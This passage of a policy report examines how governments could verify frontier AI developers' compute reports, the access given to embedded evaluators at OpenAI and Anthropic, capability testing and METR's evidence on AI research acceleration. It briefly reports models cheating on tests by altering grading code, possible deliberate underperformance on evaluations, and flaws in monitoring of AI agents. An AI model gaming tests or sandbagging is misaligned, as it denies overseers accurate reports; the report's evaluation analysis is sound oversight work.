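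Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so the two may be closer on frontier developers than on AI in general. The states have also made it easier for the federal government to take over regulation. All three laws let developers meet some of their state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). So a federal reporting law as strict as theirs would not have to double the paperwork. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

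### How workable reporting has proved

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* estimates that only a few companies currently meet both the revenue and the compute thresholds for reporting under the American laws, but predicts that the number will change. Each year, the revenue threshold excludes more developers that meet the compute threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP may now cost less than $60 million in chip time, which a well-funded start-up can afford long before it earns $500 million a year. The EU has no revenue threshold and its compute threshold is ten times lower, so its AI Office will deal with many more developers.

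The cost of complying is harder to judge, because critics' figures measure something else. CCIA argued that requiring independent audits "would create inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety", and pointed out that the EU's code of practice lets developers assess themselves. Its economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Because it covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025, it is little help in judging what a frontier developer spends to file a report.

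The companies' behaviour is better evidence of whether they can afford audits. OpenAI opposed earlier state bills of this kind but endorsed the Illinois one, including its audits, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They may have hoped to avoid something stricter, but they evidently thought they could afford an audit. Engine, which represents start-ups, worries more about the small companies that build products on frontier models and may end up bearing some of the cost.

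There is much less evidence on whether the reports are useful. By the middle of 2024, the 2023 order had produced no official report of a model above its threshold. New York's duties have not begun, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. Under EO 14409, the public may never learn how many developers came forward. California's law has been in force for eleven months, so it is the most likely source of evidence on what companies file. The Anthropic case shows that a company will sometimes report its own failures to the government, but it provides little evidence about what other companies leave out.

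Reporting duties have lasted longer in statutes than in executive orders, though the record is short. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. He could not revoke the state laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but California's law took effect the following month, and New York and Illinois have gone ahead with theirs. A court or Congress could still override these laws, and the FRONTIER Act as first introduced shows how Congress might do it.

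## Checking what developers report

Every law that uses a compute threshold relies on developers to report their own totals. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm a reported figure or could show that a developer had disclosed every run it should have. The European Commission can now impose fines and demand documents, though developers write those documents themselves.

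Verification means checking a developer's statement against evidence the developer does not control. A developer might understate the compute used to train a declared model, or not declare a model at all. Officials can check a declared figure by examining the training run's records. They will not be given records of a hidden run, so they have to find it by working out who has enough chips to carry it out and what those chips have been doing.

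### Checking a declared figure

If a developer reports training compute calculated in both of the usual ways, from the model and from the chips, officials can start by comparing the two figures. The electricity used in training allows a rough third estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Some tolerance is necessary because honest counts can differ by a factor of two, but tenfold is generous. A developer could understate its compute by a factor of three or four without exceeding that limit, which is enough to take a model from well above the EU threshold to below it. The developer also supplies every input, so the comparison is better at catching mistakes than fraud.

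A model's performance gives officials evidence about its training compute that doesn't depend on the developer's paperwork. Scaling laws link compute to loss and, less tightly, to benchmark scores, so officials can estimate from a model's scores how much compute it probably needed. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers report as clearly below the threshold. A high estimate is only a reason to ask questions, because a developer with more efficient training methods may have reached the same scores with much less compute.

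Cloud companies hold better evidence. For billing, they record how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected. Ansari rates these records as usable now. They give an upper limit on the size of a run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. Software can help separate training from other jobs using signs such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it was 95% accurate at identifying AI training across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

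These records are less convincing when the cloud company is also the developer, as Google is. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would also need help from other governments to obtain most of the records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which a developer asks its cloud company for the data and submits it as proof. A developer that has reported honestly might well prefer this to an inspection.

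### Repeating part of a training run

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme that deals with both declared and undeclared runs. In outline, it works like this:

1. Every so often, each chip records a fingerprint of the model parameters it is working on, in a log that its owner cannot alter.
2. The developer keeps a record of each run, including the data, the settings and copies of the parameters at intervals.
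3. An inspector reads the logs of some randomly chosen chips and asks the developer to match each fingerprint to a declared run.
4. The inspector picks some short stretches of the run, repeats the training from one saved copy of the parameters and checks that it ends close to the next.
5. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know which ones exist.

Repeating a random sample of a training run keeps checks affordable. If a record has 10,000 stretches and 5% are false, an inspector who repeats 59 at random has a 95% chance of hitting at least one false stretch. This takes about 0.6% of the original run's computing, or about $740,000 for the $126 million run of 2024. Sampling also helps find hidden runs. If an owner of 100,000 chips used 10,000 of them for an undeclared run, an inspector who read the logs of 44 random chips would have a 99% chance of including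 at least one chip used in that run.

Both calculations assume that nobody has falsified the logs, and the second also needs a complete list of chips. According to Erben and colleagues, the technology for such a system is not available yet, and a comprehensive version would need governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world to cooperate. But the repeat runs need no new chips, so an auditor could try them now with a willing developer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which include repeat runs. Repeat runs alone would test the record of a declared model but would not show whether the developer had trained another.

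### Finding runs that nobody declared

Banks have to identify their customers, and governments could require the same of cloud companies that rent out large numbers of chips. The 2023 US executive order included a version of this for foreign customers. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, the cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a warning at one tenth would come after about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A single cloud company could do this fairly easily, but it is harder to add up the chip-hours of a customer who uses several cloud companies. The method also doesn't cover companies that own their chips.

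To cover those owners, officials would need an inventory of chips. New chips are easier to count because TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers chips that have already been sold much harder to find. Smuggled chips may have no formal records, and states may refuse to let anyone count the chips at military sites.

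Epoch AI has tried to inventory the world's frontier AI chips, mostly from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. Somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even an inventory that missed only 1% of the chips could miss a hidden training run, because that 1% is about 200,000 chips, twice as many as xAI's Memphis cluster had when it opened.

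Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory. Their papers set a demanding standard because they ask whether governments could enforce limits on dangerous training, and a single hidden cluster might defeat such limits. A reporting law, by contrast, would still be useful if it missed a few runs. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not be directly relevant to rules based mainly on liability or on companies reporting their safety results.

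### What a data centre's power reveals

Large data centres are hard to conceal because they need so much power and cooling. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal those above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. They equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100 chips, or 1 kilowatt per chip.

An official who knows only that a data centre draws 100 MW can estimate how quickly it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If each H100 chip draws 1 kW, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site would hold 100,000 of them, and the run would take 29 days at 40% utilisation. Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers.

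| Assumptions for a 100 MW site | Chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kW per chip, 20% utilisation, 16-bit numbers | 67,000 | 88 days |
| 1 kW per chip, 40% utilisation, 16-bit numbers | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1 kW per chip, 60% utilisation, 8-bit numbers | 100,000 | 10 days |

The longest time, 88 days, is nine times the shortest. Each row gives the time if every chip works on the same run. If only half did, the times would double. Newer chips that do more work per watt would shorten them.

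If the site ran at full power for three months, the official could conclude that it had the capacity for such a run, but not that one took place. Ansari points out that power use alone does not show whether a site is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate.

The estimate is more useful for ruling out training runs. A 10 MW site, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would need 293 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, on the middle assumptions, and between 98 and 878 days on the others. A developer would struggle to hide a run of that size in one small building, but it might spread the work over several, and Barnett expects monitoring to get harder as methods for doing this improve. The same site could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, in 29 days. Satellites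 are therefore a reasonable check on runs above the American threshold but a poor one on runs just above the EU threshold.

This check will also weaken as efficiency improves. Koopmanschap and Barten consider three tasks: monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They conclude that finding hidden sites will become unworkable first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

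### Meters inside the chips

Officials would need to infer less from power use if chips reported their own activity. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic. These counters are debugging tools that the chip's firmware can access, so Ansari considers them suitable for domestic rules where companies cooperate, but weak against anyone determined to cheat.

More secure designs exist as proposals. One adds a separate processor, inside a sealed enclosure, that monitors everything going into and out of the AI chip. Another spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which checks for a licence. Ten thousand of these circuits, with up to 40,000 transistors each, would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

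Time is a bigger obstacle than space on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started now, enough chips would be in use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari would aim to make tampering visible rather than impossible, as international nuclear inspectors do. Officials would still have to decide which operations count, because even an accurate meter would record the failed experiments and safety tests that the Commission excludes.

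### Whistleblowers

An employee can already reveal a training run that nobody outside the company suspected. The EU's whistleblower protections extend to people who report breaches of the AI Act. Erben and colleagues want the Commission to consider whether these protections are enough for staff at developers and cloud companies. They suggest secure channels for anonymous reports, and confidentiality for people who give their names. Reports still need checking, and a lack of reports proves little, especially if staff are afraid to make them.

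A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to check a developer's account. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

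### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor inside the company can ask for records whose contents outsiders have to infer. Brundage and colleagues sort frontier AI audits into four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, examine the whole company and rely less on what it tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have some stake in the idea, but they openly acknowledge what auditors cannot yet do.

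Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators had occasionally worked inside a developer, as when METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot between 21 July and 11 August. Staff accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified this.

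The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was more rushed. Three outside researchers had six days on site in total and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised the same. Both companies said evaluators would have editorial independence. But in early October they were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not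 asking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic has since come closer to its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted content. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits.

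Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

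OpenAI's arrangements are much narrower. It named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended. METR will study one large reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI acknowledged was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

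A safety researcher interviewed in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that their access fell far short of an employee's. That seems right, since a newly hired researcher would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague.

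No announced assessment at either company is meant to check a compute figure or look for undeclared runs. METR's access at Anthropic may not even allow a full check of a compute figure, because calculating compute from the model requires the number of parameters, which is probably part of the architecture Anthropic may withhold. Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, though it says it will generally try to share architecture when the need is great enough. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should also see how compute is allocated. A developer's internal records of which teams used which chips would probably be more useful than any satellite image for checking compute figures and finding undeclared runs.

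### Cost, confidentiality and intrusion

The methods that work today are also mostly the least burdensome. The AI Act already makes developers document their training compute, training time and energy use, so officials need little more than staff time to compare estimates. Cloud companies already keep the billing records. Customer checks would be more burdensome, because cloud companies would have to ask customers, most of whom will never train a frontier model, who they are and what they want the chips for. Meters would affect even more people, since every buyer of a new chip would get one.

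Satellite surveillance places no burden on the developer, but companies and foreign governments may reasonably regard it as spying. Erben and colleagues would use unilateral monitoring only as a last resort, against high-risk actors whom officials suspect of persistent fraud. Using public images to locate the largest data centres is much less intrusive, and Epoch AI already does it.

Embedded evaluators pose the most serious confidentiality problem because they may see a company's best research. The companies have discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring them from working at two developers at once, according to Reuters. Both measures would protect secrets, but employees might answer evaluators less frankly with other staff watching. Only a few organisations can do this work, so barring them from serving two developers at once would soon leave some developers without a qualified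 evaluator.

Confidential evidence also limits what everyone else can check. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the report relies substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public cannot see. After the summer pilot at OpenAI, the company received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators receive full reports in some cases, which would at least let officials judge whether the public summary was fair.

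Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to the regulator, and the bank does not choose them. A government that wanted reliable compute figures could likewise appoint its own auditor, without stationing anyone permanently inside a company. Once a year, the auditor would inspect the developer's chip records, confirm the reported totals and look for large jobs that match no declared model. The auditor would need to see how many chips each job used and for how long, but usually would not need access to the model or its training data.

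## Measuring capabilities and the speed of AI research

Even a fully audited compute report would not show officials what a developer's model can do or how quickly the company is building a better one. Testing provides some of the missing information about capabilities. The pace of research became a more pressing question in 2026, as developers handed more of their own research to their models. The fullest evidence on that pace comes from a study of Anthropic, but the public cannot see most of the data that mattered to the study's conclusions.

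### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation replaces a broad worry, such as whether a model could help a novice break into a company's network, with tasks that testers can score. They usually work like this:

1. Choose an ability that matters and decide what someone who had it could do.
2. Write tasks that require it, and keep the answers off the internet so that no model trains on them.
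3. Have people attempt the same tasks, to learn how hard they are.
4. Give the model the tools a real user would have, and try different prompts until its results stop improving. Testers call this elicitation.
5. Run each task many times, score the results and read some of the transcripts.

If a model succeeds at a test without cheating, it has the ability being tested, at least under the test's conditions. A model might cheat by altering the program that marks its work instead of solving the problem. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

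A model's failure at a task proves much less than a success does. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts. Testers who make 20 attempts have an 82% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one. Testers may also miss a capability because they wrote poor prompts, left out a useful tool or gave the model too little computing power to finish.

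A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. METR looked for this in GPT-5 and concluded from the model's written reasoning that it was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Checking the reasoning works only if it reflects how the model reaches its answers, and the checklist depends on OpenAI's honesty. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

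Officials should read a model's score on a capability test as a lower limit on what the model can do. The gap between the score and the model's true ability depends mostly on how hard the testers tried to get its best performance.

### What CAISI and AISI test

Both public institutes test mainly for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409 also told American agencies to develop classified cyber tests. Neither institute can compel a company to hand over an unreleased model, so CAISI relies on its voluntary agreements and AISI on developers' cooperation. They share some expertise with private evaluators. METR, for example, is a partner of AISI, gives technical help to the EU AI Office and belongs to a NIST consortium on AI safety.

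The developer's staff may have been using the model for months before officials get access to it, and tests do not show what the staff used it for.

Knowledge tests such as DualChem are cheap to repeat on every new model. Uplift studies, the subject of CAISI's November draft, measure more directly how much a model helps. They give some people the model and others only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and they need many participants. If 6 of 20 novices succeeded with the model and 3 of 20 without it, the best estimate would be that the model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. The 95% range would run from about −10 to +40 points, so officials could not rule out that the model was useless or that it helped a great deal.

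### METR's time horizon

When a harder test replaces an outdated benchmark, scores on the two are not comparable. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, Second Thoughts' plain account of METR's method, says the time horizon solves this problem. METR puts very different tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person.

People attempt the tasks first, and METR takes the average time of the successful attempts at each task as its length. The original suite combined three sets of tasks. The easiest were 66 small steps of software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest were research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the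 curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. Both horizons measure difficulty in human working time, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

The curve has a simple formula if we use odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (50% time horizon ÷ task length)^k

A larger k means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so k is about 0.58, which determines the rest of the curve.

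| Task length for a skilled person | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The same formula puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. The curve is unreliable that far out, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the required success rate. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept 33%, while a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised would care about the 99% horizon, which the tests cannot measure well.

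### Why the newest values are imprecise

To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and it has nearly run out of them for the best models. For Opus 4.5, the uncertainty range already extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to too little data. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, about the most it could measure without new tasks, The Decoder reported.

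If a suite contains ten tasks longer than 16 hours and a model completes eight, the 95% range for its true success rate on such tasks is 44% to 97%. That range is consistent with a horizon anywhere from somewhat shorter than these tasks to far longer. Narrowing it would require more long tasks, each of which takes a skilled person days to attempt.

The human times are uncertain too. METR treats the average time for each task as exact, leaves out failed attempts, and uses an estimate when nobody succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the difference between one person and another could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. AI wrote nearly all the code for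 this reanalysis, so someone should repeat it.

The doubling time, which is how long it takes the best horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven. At that pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon amounts to about five months of progress. Officials can therefore rely more on the trend than on the level. ErnestScribbler could not test one exception. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart suggests.

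### Work that nobody can mark automatically

METR extended the suite on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models. In one of the new tasks, the model had to design an AI evaluation for METR's researchers to judge. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

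Models are improving at this kind of work, though. On evaluation design, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. These ratings rely on people's judgement, so a trend in them is much harder to establish than a trend in success rates. One of the researchers, Matt Putz, expects it to remain harder.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so developers can improve a model fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test. Choosing a research direction is harder to train for and harder to measure, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

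Company data give some idea of the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about real tasks their staff gave to AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

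Some of this gap was expected, because METR's task lengths come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist working in familiar code may be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark estimates would still be three to four times too long. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had predicted. That trend is harder to interpret, because staff choose what to delegate and probably hand over harder work as models improve. The company data are therefore a better guide to what AI contributes to research now than to how quickly models are improving.

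### Indicators of AI research automation

Training compute does not show how much of a developer's research is done by AI. If AI agents help staff find a better training method, the next model may be much more capable even if it is trained with the same number of FLOP. The training total also leaves out most of the compute used to run the agents.

People who discuss automation often confuse three quantities: the share of the work that AI does, how much more each researcher gets done, and how fast the company's models improve. These can be very different. Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run. If AI did everything else instantly, projects would finish only twice as fast, even though AI would be doing nearly all the work that people used to do.

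Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic rated the work on a scale that it applied with the help of its own models. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from the company's data and expected Claude to be leading the research by mid-2027. A rising share of automated work shows that the way people work is changing, but some of that work may be tasks that nobody would previously have bothered to do.

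Counting output measures productivity a little more directly. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this increase and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher accomplishes, though others at METR disagree. As an illustration of such a model, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would double research output. But Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of the new code were padding, useful code would have grown only fourfold, and research output would rise by about 60%.

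AI companies can survey their staff about how much AI raises their productivity. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the company had not disclosed the survey question or how long staff spent answering it. By October, staff who voted in informal Slack polls put the gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold. This was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A twelvefold gain reported by staff does not mean that Anthropic's models are improving twelve times as fast as they used to.

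Testing models on a fixed task avoids relying on people's opinions. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a piece of training code run as fast as possible, and Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold on average. Repeating the task on each new model gives a clean trend, but only for one easily checked skill.

The last indicator is the slope of a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd considers an upward bend in such an index the clearest sign that progress has sped up. The index measures the results of research instead of the effort, so it reflects every delay that AI has not removed, but it does not show what caused the bend.

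| Indicator | A figure for Anthropic | Would it rise if AI sped up only coding? | Could outsiders calculate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% | Yes | No |
| Code merged per contributor | 8 times the 2021–24 level | Yes | No |
| Staff's own estimates | About 12 times as productive | Yes | No |
| Speed-up on a fixed coding task | About 3 times, for Opus 4 | Yes | For released models, if they had the task |
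| Slope of a capability index | About 1.9 times the earlier slope | Only if it led to better models | For released models |

### METR's criticism of the February risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. A review METR published in May found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

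METR's broader objection was that the argument considered only full automation. Even if a company's staff still did some of every job, the company could be moving much faster than before, and that could also be dangerous. METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR still agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It had found in its own tests that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key areas, and nobody had reported the model automating any of those areas. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. An official who read only that METR agreed would not have learned that the company's case was inadequate.

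### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much better evidence for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, trends in training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, counts of code, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff and met often with the two it considered best informed about measuring acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased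 models itself.

METR's main calculation compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. For unreleased models, METR could use the day most employees got access in place of a release date. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in 12 months as it would have made in 23 months at the earlier rate.

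The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. The index has no natural unit, so the analyst has to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and this can stretch or compress the top of the scale. METR got values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

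The benchmark result by itself is therefore fairly weak evidence. Most of the METR team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. They based this judgement partly on evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish.

METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer internal models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of those models finished training between July and October. From public models alone, thezvi notes, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the trend had otherwise not changed. A government that sees models only at release has the same limited evidence.

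### How much of it was AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Officials who tracked only training compute would have seen the usual growth and missed the change. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

That percentage is a subjective estimate, and it does not mean that AI did 80% of the research. On the simplest reading, AI supplied 80% of the increase in speed, which is 0.72 of the extra 0.9 times the old rate. Without AI, Anthropic would still have been improving its models 1.18 times as fast as before. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9 divided by 1.18), less than the doubling in the headlines.

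The interviews suggest how AI might speed up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Staff said that AI mostly assists people and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. Anthropic's researchers had not agreed on how much of the acceleration to credit to AI.

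METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no evidence of significant ones. But its understanding changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in this finding.

### The redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions, and acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

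Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make the study harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against showing them to officials in confidence. Naam called the redactions irresponsible, given what Anthropic says about the stakes, and contrasted them with OpenAI's monthly figures.

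METR does not accept payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although developers give it free access to their models. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, but it is hard to say which finding would have helped the company, because faster progress might please investors and worry regulators.

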